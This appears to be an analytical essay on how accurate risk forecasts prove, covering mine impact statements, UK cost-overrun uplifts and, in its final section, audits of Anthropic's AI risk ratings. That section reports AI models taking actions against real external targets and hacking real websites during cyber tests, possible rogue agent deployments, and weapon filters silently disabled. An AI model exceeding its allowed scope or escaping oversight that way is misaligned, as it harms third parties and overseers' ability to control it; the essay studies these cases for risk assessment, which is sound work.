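The assessors mostly recognised the hazard. Their mistake at most of these mines was to assume that liners, covers and water treatment would deal with it. The risk factors were also visible beforehand. Thirteen mines were close to surface water and had rock that was likely to release acid or contaminants. Eleven of them breached surface water standards, and assessors had predicted that ten of those eleven wouldn't.

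Nearly all the statements predicted acceptable water quality, and Kuipers and colleagues explain that, with a few exceptions, the agency could not have approved the mine otherwise. A forecast of "acceptable" can only be wrong by being too optimistic, so the number of errors is more informative than the fact that they all favoured the mining company. If "acceptable" had meant a 20% chance of a breach, which is a generous reading, about five of the 25 mines would be expected to have one. Nineteen did, an observed-to-expected ratio of 3.8. It is hard to think of a reading of "acceptable" that would make these forecasts unbiased.

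This study could be biased. Earthworks, which campaigns against the damage done by mining, made its publication possible. The sample also wasn't random, because the researchers needed mines with accessible water data, and regulators may collect more data where they already suspect trouble. But the 25 mines resembled the larger set in climate, type of ore and distance from water, and both regulators and industry consultants commented on drafts. The sample would have to be very skewed for a modest failure rate to appear as 76%.

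Sponsors' bias may also not fully explain the optimism, since a public agency was responsible for most of the mine statements and they were still far too optimistic. The agencies may have relied on the companies' data. The rule itself may also have encouraged optimism, because anyone who wanted a mine to go ahead needed the same favorable prediction.

Assessors elsewhere were similarly confident in mitigation. *Scientific shortcomings in environmental impact statements internationally* (Singh, Lerner and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 68 statements from seven jurisdictions, most of them begun between 2012 and 2015. About 13 of them rated impacts both before and after mitigation. Those statements listed 447 significant impacts for which the developer proposed mitigation, and rated 425 of them as not significant after mitigation. None of the 68 statements assessed both how effective the mitigation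 would be and how uncertain that was.

The study assessed rigour and did not measure outcomes, so the remedies may have worked. Singh and colleagues also acknowledge that the process may screen out harmful projects early, leaving mostly benign ones to assess. Their nine mining statements make this harder to believe. Acid drainage can continue for decades or centuries after a mine closes, so a forecast that stops after four years will miss most of the harm, however good its chemistry is. Most of the nine covered no more than four years after closure, and only one used a period in line with the scientific literature.

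Drayson checked outcomes at seven English development sites. Developers had at least partly carried out 84.1% of the ecological mitigation measures that she could audit. But of ten grassland and waterside habitat measures whose effectiveness she examined, only three had achieved their stated goals. Ten is a small sample, but the gap suggests that a regulator who only confirms that a safeguard exists will get a much more favorable picture than one who tests whether it works. In her sample, better-written assessments were associated with better implementation, but not with more effective results.

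Mitigation can work, especially when the developer has already seen it fail. One of the plants that Morrison-Saunders studied processed mineral sands and gave off hydrogen sulphide, a gas that smells of rotten eggs. The pollution controls on the first stage worked badly, which was unexpected. Two years later the owners proposed doubling the plant's capacity, promised better equipment on both the old and new halves, and predicted lower emissions overall. The smell largely went away, with only an occasional complaint.

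### Forecasts of jobs and tax

Assessments also predict benefits, which officials weigh against the environmental harm. The largest audit since 2020, *Does regulation delay mines?* (2024), compares forecast and actual benefits for 27 British Columbia mines that the province had approved since 1995 and whose owners expected them to open by 2022. Seven opened on time, seven opened late, and the other 13 had never operated by April 2024. Where data were available, production was 77% below forecast, employment was 82% below, and the mines paid none of the company taxes their owners had forecast.

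These numbers are partly a product of the method. The audit counts every year of delay as a zero and ignores anything a mine produces after its planned closing date. A mine that opened five years late and then ran exactly as planned would show a large shortfall. Many mines had too little data to calculate anything.

An earlier audit found smaller gaps for three coal mines that did operate. The mines provided 59% of the forecast employment and 34% of the forecast tax between 1999 and 2019, according to CTV News' *B.C. coal mines' economic impact overstated, thwarting environmental analysis*. The province's mining association called the information outdated and said it misrepresented the industry's economic impact.

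Even with these caveats, the forecast errors clearly favour the sponsor. Officials' selection of projects with attractive forecasts probably explains little of this, because they granted certificates to 33 mining projects over the period and refused only five. Selection could have happened earlier, though, when companies decided which mines to propose.

Overstating a project's benefits is a different error from understating its harm. If a mine never opens, the forecast of jobs was too high, but the mine doesn't pollute a river. The main reasons for delay were economic, such as falling metal prices, so the delays are better evidence of how well companies forecast markets than of how well they forecast damage. Both errors still affect a decision in the same way, by making a project look more worthwhile than it is.

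### Trivial successes and serious failures

All the accuracy rates above give each prediction equal weight. Morrison-Saunders explains that this can mislead, because an assessment might correctly predict many minor, reversible effects but fail to deal properly with a single major, irreversible one. An audit would then report a high success rate even though the environment was in poor condition.

An assessment can get most of its predictions right and still greatly underestimate the total damage. Suppose an assessment for a factory contains 50 predictions. Forty-nine of them are forecasts of $10,000 of damage each from dust, noise or traffic, and all are correct. The fiftieth is that leaks into the groundwater will cause $100,000 of damage, but they cause $50 million. Although 98% of the predictions are correct, the total damage is $50.49 million, about 86 times the forecast of $590,000.

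The Norwegian results are somewhat like this. If a transport forecast counts as a success when it is within 30%, 15 of the 19 comparisons were successes, again 79%. The four misses were the groundwater failure and three traffic forecasts that were off by more than 30%.

Trivial predictions are common enough to matter. In the Western Australian cases, 32% of the predictions were unrelated to any issue that decision-makers had identified as significant. One remedy is to score the significant predictions separately, using a list fixed before the outcomes were known. Otherwise, knowing what went wrong may bias an auditor's judgment of what was significant, in either direction.

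Teigland distinguishes audits that check each prediction in turn from audits that first identify a project's most important impacts and then check whether the assessment predicted them. Only the second kind can find impacts that the assessment missed. But an auditor who looks only at harms that occurred will miss predicted harms that never happened, and so will tend to conclude that assessments are too optimistic. A regulator who wants to know the average error needs both kinds of audit.

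Morrison-Saunders, building on work by Bailey and Hobbs, argues more radically that auditors should care less about whether predictions were accurate and more about whether the assessment led to good management. In his six cases, 31 impacts needed a response and 28 got one, even though the assessments had mispredicted or missed 18 of those 28. At one dam, for example, the developer predicted that eel-like fish called lampreys would get past the wall by travelling overland. When the managers saw that the lampreys couldn't, they smoothed the wall's corners and put up a mesh to guide the fish, and the migration recovered.

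This is a good argument against treating accuracy as the only goal, but it works best for harms that people notice quickly and can undo, such as a blocked fish migration. It is much weaker for contaminated groundwater. Officials who rely on a forecast to decide whether to approve the next project still need to know how large the errors in such forecasts usually are.

### Why follow-up stayed rare

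Nobody involved in a project gains much from checking its forecasts. Monitoring costs money, and a developer that builds only one power station has little use for lessons about the next. The planning authority has already made its decision. Consultants may prefer not to know how accurate their forecasts were. EIANZ suggests that assessors avoid expressing uncertainty partly because they want to appear confident and avoid challenge, and a published list of their past errors would make both harder.

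For a long time, the law didn't require follow-up. The Netherlands made it a legal requirement in 1986 and New Zealand in 1991, but Teigland found few other countries with any organised system for learning from results. European Union and UK rules now require monitoring. *Accountability and Transparency in British Columbia's Mining Sector* (Al Bouchi, Collard and Dempsey, 2025) reports that no government agency in the province systematically checks whether mines deliver the benefits that helped to justify their approval.

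Outsiders who try to do this work soon run into missing records. Kuipers and colleagues spent about 16 months collecting impact statements from American agencies and libraries, and obtained documents for 71 of the 137 large mines that federal law covered. No single place held all the statements, and some states kept their water data only in disorganised paper files.

A reasonable argument against follow-up studies is that errors in old forecasts may be a poor guide to new ones if technology and circumstances change. Teigland takes this seriously, since the causes of past effects may not be the causes of future ones. But he points out that few projects are so unusual that no earlier case is relevant, and that even an apparently unique project may be a special case of something familiar.

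Practitioners' recommendations have become more concrete. The International Association for Impact Assessment consulted its members on a draft before publishing *Guidance for Implementing the Impact Assessment Follow-up International Best Practice Principles* (Morrison-Saunders and Arts, 2024), which gives detailed advice on how to carry out follow-up. Singh and colleagues want regulators to have enough staff and expertise to audit predictions themselves. They also propose that assessors no longer treat an impact as solved unless the proposed remedy has already worked in a comparable setting. Under that rule, assessors of the American mines would have needed evidence that the remedies would work, which was the assumption that most often proved wrong.

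Tennøy and colleagues recommend giving predictions as ranges, making more use of earlier follow-up studies, and stating the uncertainty in every document. Uncertainty tended to be dropped before it reached decision-makers. In their sample, four of 15 technical reports did not describe it at all, compared with seven of 11 impact assessments based on such reports and seven of 13 final planning and decision documents.

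Forecasters could also make checking easier by giving figures for intermediate dates. Most of the housing forecasts for Hinkley Point C were for the peak of construction, so no one could check them against results from the early years.

Teigland describes an alternative for cases where prediction is too hard, called "limits to acceptable change". The parties agree beforehand how much noise, pollution or lost water flow they will tolerate, then choose a few indicators and monitor them. If an indicator approaches its limit, the developer has to act. This doesn't require an accurate forecast, but it only works if the indicator changes early enough that someone can still stop the damage.

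## How governments correct optimistic project estimates

The audits of environmental assessments seldom affected the next assessment, but the British government uses past errors more directly to correct new estimates of public spending. Since 2003, officials who want money for a road, hospital or computer system have had to raise their cost estimate by a standard percentage, called an *uplift*, based on how far similar projects went over budget.

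### The Treasury's table

The UK Treasury used to allow for optimism only indirectly. When officials appraise a project, they shrink future costs and benefits by a fixed percentage per year, called the discount rate. The Treasury's rate was 6%, which included an unstated allowance for risk. Mott MacDonald's *Review of Large Public Procurement in the UK* (2002) explains why this worked badly. A single rate makes the same allowance for every project, however risky, and a high rate favours projects whose costs come later, because it shrinks distant costs the most.

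The Treasury had commissioned the review from Mott MacDonald, an engineering consultancy, while revising the *Green Book*, its manual for appraising public spending. According to Hansard (2001), the official record of parliamentary debates, a minister said in October 2001 that the review would measure cost overruns, delays and benefit shortfalls over a 20-year period.

The Treasury supplied a list of 60 projects and the consultants added 20, but the consultants could find enough information on only 50. All had cost more than £40 million in 2001 prices. Where a department had more than ten suitable projects in a programme, only the largest went into the sample. So the sample wasn't random, and the 30 projects left out for lack of information may have gone better or worse than the rest.

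The review measured what it called optimism bias with a simple formula:

optimism bias = (actual − estimated) ÷ estimated × 100%

The formula covers any error, honest or deliberate, although the name suggests a psychological cause. On projects that the government paid for in the traditional way, capital costs were on average 47% above the estimate and the works took 17% longer than planned. The average cost overrun on privately financed projects was 1%, but the consultants measured it from a later and more detailed estimate, so the two cost figures aren't comparable.

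Benefits fell short by only 2%, but this figure is unreliable. Some business cases didn't list the expected benefits, and most projects had no later appraisal, so the researchers often had to rely on an interviewee's opinion. The environmental auditors also struggled with vague predictions and missing data.

To find the causes, the researchers divided each overrun among a list of possible reasons, again relying partly on interviewees' interpretations. The most common major cause was an inadequate business case, meaning that nobody had properly defined what the project had to deliver. The consultants then proposed uplifts for each type of project, which the Treasury adopted in HM Treasury's *Supplementary Green Book Guidance*:

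| Project type | Examples | Capital cost, upper to lower | Duration of works, upper to lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard buildings | Offices, general hospitals | 24% to 2% | 4% to 1% |
| Non-standard buildings | Specialist hospitals, refurbishments | 51% to 4% | 39% to 2% |
| Standard civil engineering | Most new roads | 44% to 3% | 20% to 1% |
| Non-standard civil engineering | Innovative rail projects, upgrades | 66% to 6% | 25% to 3% |
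| Equipment and development | Software, new technology | 200% to 10% | 54% to 10% |

For outsourced services, the uplift applies to operating costs and runs from 41% down to zero.

The "upper" value is roughly the average past overrun, not a worst case. That overrun is measured from the outline business case, an early stage of planning. The "lower" value is the target for a well-managed project by the time the main contract is awarded.

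Some of the figures also involve judgement. For equipment projects, the recorded cost overrun was 214%, which was greatly affected by one project, and the table rounds it down to 200%. For civil engineering, Mott MacDonald recorded longer delays on standard projects (34%) than on non-standard ones (15%), the reverse of what it expected. The table gives 20% for standard projects and 25% for non-standard ones. Mott MacDonald said it adjusted its results for recent improvements in project management, which could explain the cut from 34% to 20% but not the rise from 15% to 25%.

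### A £100 million hospital

The Treasury's guidance gives the example of a specialist hospital with an estimated capital cost of £100 million. The hospital counts as a non-standard building, so its planners start with the upper uplift of 51%, which raises the estimate to £151 million.

Planners can then reduce the uplift for each known cause of overruns they have dealt with. Each cause is weighted by its share of past overruns on this type of project. Planners multiply this weight by a mitigation factor between 0 (nothing done) and 1 (fully dealt with).

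| Cause of past overruns | Share of overrun | Mitigation factor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor contractor | 5% | 1.0 | 5% |
| Complex design | 3% | 1.0 | 3% |
| Inadequate business case | 23% | 0.4 | 9.2% |
| Poor information about the project | 6% | 1.0 | 6% |
| Site problems | 1% | 1.0 | 1% |
| Total | | | about 24% |

The planners earned the full reduction for design, for example, by reusing a design that had recently worked on a similar project and hiring the people behind it. They earned only 40% of the possible reduction for the business case because it still lacked detail. The remaining uplift is 76% of 51%, or about 39%, and the estimate becomes £139 million. They also add the £0.89 million they spent managing these risks.

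In this example, spending less than £1 million on risk management cuts the estimate by £12 million, so the sponsor has a strong motive to claim that it has dealt with a risk. The Treasury anticipated this and asks for "clear and tangible evidence", which someone independent should verify, before the uplift is reduced. If the uplift is still high late in planning, officials should normally withhold approval or attach conditions, which gives sponsors a reason to actually manage the risks.

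The weights are a weaker part of the method because they record what people thought had caused earlier overruns. Mott MacDonald did not test whether removing a cause would reduce the overrun by the share assigned to it.

### Reference class forecasting

The Treasury's table gives an average for each type of project, but a government may want more than average protection against going over budget. *Procedures for Dealing with Optimism Bias in Transport Planning* (Flyvbjerg, 2004) gave the UK's Department for Transport a way to choose how much protection to have.

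Flyvbjerg and his colleagues collected data on 258 transport projects and found that about nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was 45% for rail, 34% for bridges and tunnels, and 20% for roads.

His method, *reference class forecasting*, puts into practice Kahneman and Tversky's remedy for the planning fallacy, which was to look at how similar cases turned out. It works as follows:

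1. Choose a *reference class*, a set of finished projects similar enough to the new one to supply a base rate.
2. Calculate the percentage overrun of each and rank them from lowest to highest.
3. Decide what chance of going over budget is acceptable.
4. Find the overrun that only this share of past projects exceeded. This is the uplift.
5. Raise the new project's estimate by that percentage.

Suppose ten past railways had overruns of −10%, 0%, 10%, 20%, 30%, 40%, 50%, 60%, 80% and 150% (invented numbers). A government that accepts an even chance of going over budget needs an uplift of 30%, because five of the ten overran by more than that. If it accepts a one-in-five chance, it needs 60%, and for one in ten it needs 80%. The average overrun is 43%, higher than the 30% uplift, because one railway overran by 150%.

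Drawing on Flyvbjerg's work, Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues (2025) report in *Reference class forecasting* that rail estimates need an uplift of 40% for an even chance of an overrun and 68% for a one-in-ten chance. A railway estimated at £1 billion would therefore need a budget of £1.4 billion or £1.68 billion. Cantarelli and colleagues doubt that many funders would accept the second figure after officials had supposedly finished the estimate. But a compromise uplift of 20% or 30% might be too small to prevent an overrun and still large enough to encourage loose spending.

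The Department for Transport has since updated its evidence with Oxford Global Projects' *Updating the evidence behind the optimism bias uplifts for transport appraisals*, which added more past projects to each class. The department had academics from four universities check the work, and their review is De Reyck, Grushka-Cockayne and colleagues (2021), *Peer Review Optimism Bias Research*.

### The rules in 2026

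HM Treasury's *The Green Book (2026)* still requires officials to adjust for optimism at the start of every appraisal by raising the expected cost and duration and lowering the expected benefits. They should base the size of the adjustment on the average gap between their organisation's past forecasts and the results, and on similar proposals elsewhere. They may use the generic table only if their organisation lacks such evidence.

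This order of preference makes sense, because a department's own errors are probably a better guide to its next forecast than a national average. But a department can only use its own errors if it keeps its old forecasts and compares them with results. Departments that don't will still be using a table based on projects from the 1980s and 1990s.

HM Treasury's *Examples of appraisal calculations* (June 2026) shows how planners can reduce the uplift by preventing a risk. Its worked examples follow a £100 million infrastructure project called Spruce. Because Spruce is non-standard civil engineering, the uplift is 66%, the same figure as in 2002, and the total is £166 million. The planners then identify a risk that would add £30 million to the cost, and spend £10 million to prevent it completely. They subtract the £30 million from the £66 million uplift, leaving £36 million. The project now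 has a cost of £110 million and a contingency of £36 million, for a total of £146 million.

Here the reduction depends on the planners' own estimate of how expensive a risk would have been, whereas in the hospital example it depended on how much a given cause had contributed to past overruns. If planners exaggerate the risk they have prevented, the uplift shrinks by too much.

Taking off the full £30 million may also be too generous, because the 66% is an average over projects where such risks sometimes materialised and sometimes didn't. If the risk had a 50% chance of occurring, it would account for only £15 million of an average overrun. The example doesn't include the risk's probability.

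### Did overruns fall?

The best evidence that uplifts work comes from *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021), which examined 39 large British transport projects that the government approved after 2003 and that were finished before 2019. Their average cost overrun was 5%, compared with 38% for traditional and privately financed projects combined in Mott MacDonald's sample from before the reform.

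Part of this fall comes from differences between the two studies. Park measured overruns from the budget at construction approval, when the design was complete, whereas Mott MacDonald mostly started from an earlier business case. Mott MacDonald had found that estimates become less optimistic as a project progresses, so a later starting point would reduce the measured overrun even if nothing else changed. Of Park's 39 projects, 35 were roads, while the earlier sample also included hospitals, prisons, defence and computer systems. Park's sample also included only projects that started and finished within about 15 years, which may have excluded some of the most troubled ones.

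Overruns can also shrink without projects becoming cheaper. Suppose that costs continued to exceed the original estimates by 47%, and officials simply raised every estimate by 44%. The overrun against the new budget would be 1.47 ÷ 1.44 − 1, or about 2%. The forecasts would be better, because ministers would know roughly what projects would cost, but the smaller overrun would not show that anyone had managed the work better.

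Results still varied widely between projects. More than half came in under budget, while the worst overran by 176%. With so much variation and only 39 projects, the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 8% under budget to 18% over, though even 18% is well below 38%.

Park also looked at 68 American projects to check whether forecasting had improved everywhere. Their planners had used a different method, simulating many possible combinations of costs to find a budget with a 70% chance of being enough. Only 53% of the projects stayed within budget. The British planners had aimed for 50% and achieved 62%. With 39 British projects, chance alone would produce a result at least that good about one time in ten, so the result is only weak evidence that the British budgets were more cautious than intended. The American shortfall is much harder to attribute to chance.

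Park then adjusted the British budgets to the American standard of 70%. On this basis, the British projects came in an average of 4.7% under budget and the American ones 7.7% over. The difference was statistically significant across all projects together, but not for roads alone, which made up most of the sample. The American comparison makes a general improvement in forecasting a less likely explanation, but it can't rule out other differences between the two countries.

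The wider research, including 61 articles reviewed by Cantarelli and colleagues, mostly favours reference class forecasting. In a study of 420 public buildings in Turkey, the method made cost forecasts more accurate. Research on Icelandic roads found no pressing need for it because existing forecasts were already fairly good, and a long study of one Danish megaproject found that it didn't improve the estimates. Park points out that many earlier tests only worked out what the method would have predicted for completed projects. Such tests leave out how sponsors behave when they know an uplift will be added.

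More cautious estimates can also stop good projects. One study in the review applied the method to 57 hydropower projects financed by the World Bank. The method would have prevented some dams that lost money, but it would also have rejected some whose benefits exceeded their costs. It would not have improved the group's overall economic performance.

In Britain, too, estimates have remained optimistic despite the guidance. The National Audit Office, which audits government spending, drew on its past reports and found that unrealistic estimates persisted and frequently undermined value for money, even though public managers widely recognised the problem.

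### Edinburgh's trams

Reference class forecasting was first used in practice on Line 2, a proposed tram line in Edinburgh. Flyvbjerg presents this case as an example of the method in *From Nobel Prize to project management*. Another Edinburgh tram line, Line 1a, later went far over budget.

The budget for line 1a was £545 million. The Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 25* puts the cost of a shortened version at £835.7 million, 53% more than the budget for the whole line. The later extension to Newhaven, which completed the route, was estimated to cost £207.3 million. Together they come to more than £1,043 million, 91% over the line 1a budget.

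The company in charge, tie, had a risk policy and paid advisers, and it set out to eliminate some risks, transfer or control others, and quantify them, according to the Edinburgh Tram Inquiry's *Chapter 21*. But the inquiry found that tie underestimated the cost because it failed to follow the guidance on optimism bias when it prepared its business cases, The Herald reported. Lord Hardie, who led the inquiry, called the 2007 business cases "misleading" and said they did not represent the project's risk allowance, according to The Independent.

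The tram project therefore suggests that a rule about uplifts achieves little if nobody makes the sponsor follow it. It is weaker evidence about whether a proper uplift works. The Scottish government's transport agency might have enforced the rule, but ministers had told it to scale back its role. Railway Gazette's *Edinburgh tram* reports that the inquiry concluded this removed important safeguards.

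Even a full uplift might not have been enough. Suppose the £545 million had included no allowance for risk, which is the assumption that gives the highest totals after uplift. Adding 40%, the rail figure for an even chance of an overrun, gives £763 million. Adding 68% gives £916 million, enough for the shortened line but not for the whole route. Inflation accounts for part of the remaining gap, because the council did not consider the extension's business case until 2019.

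The inquiry found that the project failed mainly because of the construction contract, whose terms led to disputes that stopped work. An uplift can set aside money for a bad contract but can't improve its terms. The inquiry still recommended that future business cases take account of optimism bias, and the business case for the Newhaven extension had included £50 million for it.

### How to measure an overrun, and what causes it

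Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui, who study construction management, are among the most persistent critics of Flyvbjerg's work. He measures overruns from the decision to build, but they argue for a later starting point, such as the price at contract award, because the design has mostly settled by then.

Suppose officials approve a bridge at £100 million, sign a contract for £130 million after changes to the design, and eventually pay £143 million. The overrun is 43% measured against the approved amount but 10% measured against the contract price.

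Both figures are correct, but they measure different things. The second is a reasonable gauge of how well the builder controlled costs. But if officials approve projects on an early estimate, an uplift based on contract prices will be too small.

The two sides also disagree about causes. Love and his colleagues attribute overruns mainly to complexity, uncertainty and the ordinary limits of forecasting. They note that estimators can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic, and that large projects use teams of estimators, who may correct each other's biases. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues replied that the root cause is bias, because an unbiased planner would expect the usual amount of complexity and budget for it. They also accused Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui of breaking all five of the basic rules that Flyvbjerg's group set out for studying overruns.

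Cantarelli and colleagues consider the cause of cost overruns unsettled, and cite work arguing that bias and honest error both contribute. But the case for an uplift doesn't depend on the cause. If railways cost 40% more than estimated on average, a minister should expect the next one to do the same, whether the reason is wishful thinking or difficult ground.

The cause of the optimism matters more when sponsors can respond to the correction. Flyvbjerg thought that reference class forecasting had little potential where strategic misrepresentation was the main problem. Kahneman told Park that it should work there too if an independent body does the checking, because it replaces the sponsor's judgement with past results. Park's findings fit Kahneman's view, since one would expect strong political pressure on public transport projects. However, Park couldn't observe how much of the original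 optimism was deliberate.

### Choosing the reference class

A reference class must be large enough to give a reliable distribution, but the broader it is, the less its projects may have in common with the new one. In one study of 52 projects, matching on more characteristics made the forecasts more accurate but less reliable, because fewer cases were left.

Sponsors can also lower the estimate by classifying a building as standard. Under the Treasury's table, a £100 million building becomes £124 million if it is standard and £151 million if it is non-standard, a difference of £27 million. The guidance limits this discretion by treating a project as non-standard if it is innovative, mostly unique, or highly complex or difficult. If only part of a building is non-standard, the guidance averages the two uplifts, weighted by value, so a building that is 30% non-standard gets an uplift of 32.1%.

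Some projects have no close precedents. Nobody has built a fusion power plant, for example, so researchers have proposed comparing one with other projects of similar novelty and complexity. Mott MacDonald also ended up grouping projects partly by novelty. It first grouped them by sector, but found that typical prisons and typical hospitals had similar overruns, so it regrouped them into standard and non-standard projects.

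Love and his colleagues object that even a good reference class can only capture known risks, because new kinds of surprises can't be modelled beforehand. Flyvbjerg answers that past overruns already include the cost of risks nobody foresaw. This is persuasive if new projects meet about as many surprises as old ones, but a forecast based on past overruns gives no protection against a surprise far worse than any on record. The 2026 Green Book accepts this limit and warns that the usual ranges often fail to capture rare events with extreme costs, such as a pandemic.

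Flyvbjerg emphasises that a few projects overrun enormously. Budgeting for these would require uplifts of 200% or 300%, which he and the journalist Dan Gardner regard as impractical. They suggest identifying the problems that could cost the most and preventing them. Cantarelli and colleagues reply that nobody has a statistical basis for deciding how much to cut the uplift for a given amount of prevention. The hospital and Spruce examples both have this weakness.

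### Counting the same risk twice

Estimates usually already contain a contingency, an allowance for things going wrong. If officials add an uplift, they may pay for the same risk twice. Love and colleagues have called the method a "contingency on a contingency".

Whether officials count contingency twice depends on how the past estimates treated it. If those estimates included contingency and projects still overran by 40%, the new estimate should include it too before officials add the 40%. If the past estimates left it out, the new one should also leave it out, because otherwise officials would count it twice. Mott MacDonald could not always tell whether the estimates behind its figures included contingency, so the Treasury's table may lead to some double counting.

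The 2026 rules try to solve this by defining contingency as the remaining uplift plus the value of any identified risk that the planners have not prevented. In the Spruce example, the planners have prevented the only identified risk, so the second part is zero. If they had found the £30 million risk and done nothing about it, the formula, read literally, would give a contingency of £66 million plus the value of that risk, or up to £96 million in total. The £66 million comes from past projects that also faced unprevented risks, so this seems to count the risk twice. It would also penalise planners for identifying a risk they couldn't prevent.

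### Lower first estimates and higher spending

A sponsor that knows the uplift in advance can cancel it out by submitting a lower estimate. If the uplift is 50% and the sponsor wants the adjusted cost to be £100 million, it can submit an estimate of £66.7 million. Cantarelli and colleagues cite several studies that raise this concern, and the problem would be most serious if the uplift never changed.

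One remedy is to keep recalculating the uplift from recent projects. If sponsors submit lower estimates, overruns will grow and the uplift will rise. But this takes years because the projects have to finish first, and honest sponsors would receive the same higher uplift as dishonest ones. An independent estimate of the base cost would work sooner. Park's results are some evidence that gaming has not cancelled out the British uplifts, because overruns would probably have stayed near their old level if it had. However, Park measured the overruns at a late stage, which weakens this inference.

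But a generous budget may encourage people to spend it. Contractors who know that a £100 million road has £140 million available may bargain less hard or agree to expensive changes. Some projects might stay within budget only because the budget was too large. More than half of Park's British projects came in below budget, which suggests that sponsors don't always spend the whole allowance, but doesn't show what they would have spent with less.

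Under the Treasury's approach, officials use the contingency to work out how much the government might have to pay, but they normally don't give it to the project's managers. Flyvbjerg and colleagues similarly recommend several layers of control over who can release it. This separates the forecast from the spending limit, so ministers can plan for £140 million while the managers still have to try to build the road for £100 million.

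## How AI developers' own risk judgements have held up so far

The consultants behind the British Treasury's first uplifts had 50 finished projects to work from. For AI, only a handful of developers' risk judgements have later been checked, and most of them are Anthropic's. In the clearest case, Anthropic itself announced that one of its ratings had been too low.

### Filters that were off for eleven months

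In its first company-wide risk report, published in February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk of its models helping someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low". In August it raised the rating to "low". The new rating applies to the risk as it stood in February, so the company was correcting its earlier judgement.

The reason was that its bioweapon filters had failed on contractors' chats. Outside vendors supply people who talk to Anthropic's models and give feedback on the answers. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use switched off the filters on these feedback platforms from May 2025, when Anthropic first released models with this protection, until April 2026. It also switched off logging, so no reviewer saw the chats that the filters would have caught. About 50,000 people, vetted by the vendors but not by Anthropic, had access and produced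 around 133 million exchanges.

Anthropic then had one of its models, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything people had typed during those months. It marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams had produced 757 of these, and another 378 came from exercises to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen test transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, although a handful of conversations covered knowledge with both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

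This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it depends on how thorough Sonnet 5's search was, because people read only 92 transcripts and would not have seen anything the model missed.

The assumption in February that the filters covered the company's models was false, and the rating was one step too low. As far as anyone knows, no harm followed, so an auditor who counted only harm would record a success. Checking the safeguard would reveal a failure that lasted most of a year.

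Anthropic wrote that its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so it had not estimated the chance of a filter failure on them. Measures of optimism normally leave out omissions, but an auditor can count this one because Anthropic had given an overall rating that was supposed to cover every route to a weapon.

Anthropic's error was clearly on the optimistic side. It resembles the mistakes at American metal mines, where assessors recognised the hazard and assumed that the remedy would work. The size of the error is unknown because Anthropic attached no probabilities to its ratings. The step from "very low" to "low" could mean that the risk was twice as high as the company had thought, or fifty times. Part of the change may also reflect new doubt about its other safeguards, since Anthropic said the discovery pointed to an "increased likelihood of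 other, similar issues unknown to us". It is sensible to trust the other safeguards less after one was off for eleven months without anyone noticing.

A second failure on the same platforms came to light in April 2026, when an outsider told Anthropic that a few contractors had obtained an access key and were using models without permission. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of the company's most capable models, running without the biological filters. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it's not obvious that the company would have found out without the tip.

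Of the three possible causes of optimism, strategic misrepresentation fits this case worst. A company that wanted to mislead people about its February rating could have left it uncorrected. However, commercial motives can also affect how hard a company looks for problems, and the correction doesn't show whether they did.

### A higher rating for newer models

Most press coverage of the August report led with a different change. Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings, also from "very low" to "low". The new rating covers the period up to 15 July 2026 and newer models, mainly Mythos 5 and the unreleased Model 2, so it isn't a second correction. The February rating may have been right for the models that existed then.

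Anthropic attributed the increase to recent disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. The main one came from the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The institute gave several models a hacking exercise, with internet access and without the normal safeguards. In 10 of 122 runs, models took a total of 19 actions against real targets outside the exercise, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The tests took place between 25 and 28 July, after the period the report covers, but Mythos 5 was one of the models rated in the report.

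Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but said it had chosen "low" because it was now less certain. Senior people at the company argued on both sides of the decision, according to The Next Web. This detail comes from a review of the draft by an instance of Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal messages and documents. The review described the misalignment chapter as candid, but described part of the report as "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic accepted the criticism as fair and published the report without expanding on the point. The review was hardly independent, since Mythos 5 was the product under assessment, but the model had access to more internal material than most outsiders would.

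The blogger thezvi went through the argument claim by claim and agreed with the higher rating, but found several of the arguments weak, including the one that Anthropic would notice if its models were seriously misbehaving. The company had run a test 141,006 times without realising that the models could reach the open internet, and in three cases the models hacked real websites. Anthropic discovered this only in a large review of old records, which it started after similar trouble at OpenAI.

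These incidents could count indirectly against the February rating if Anthropic had relied on the same confidence in its monitoring then. But a fair audit has to assess the risk the February models posed, and tests of Mythos 5 don't measure that.

An outside assessment of roughly the same period is a better comparison. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered AI agents in use inside companies, with the cooperation of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR assessed the risk of a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents could plausibly have started a small one but could not have made it very hard to stop. This sounds less reassuring than the "very low" rating but is compatible with it, because a small rogue deployment that staff can shut down is not a catastrophe. METR also expected such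 deployments to become harder to stop in the following months, so a rating that was right in March could soon have been out of date.

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment chapter of the August report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight. Reviewers who have only the company's report can find flaws in its argument, but they can't discover that a filter is switched off if the company doesn't know it either.

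Anthropic's 2025 report on sabotage, which also rated the risk "very low", is even harder to score because any outcome short of a catastrophe is compatible with that rating. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic also meant the rating to apply to some future models, within a stated scope.

### A survey of sixteen employees

The February report also concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from AI automating research was very low. The concern is that a model able to do research by itself could produce dangerous technology, including better AI, faster than people could oversee it. This time the conclusion seems to have been right, but the evidence for it was poor.

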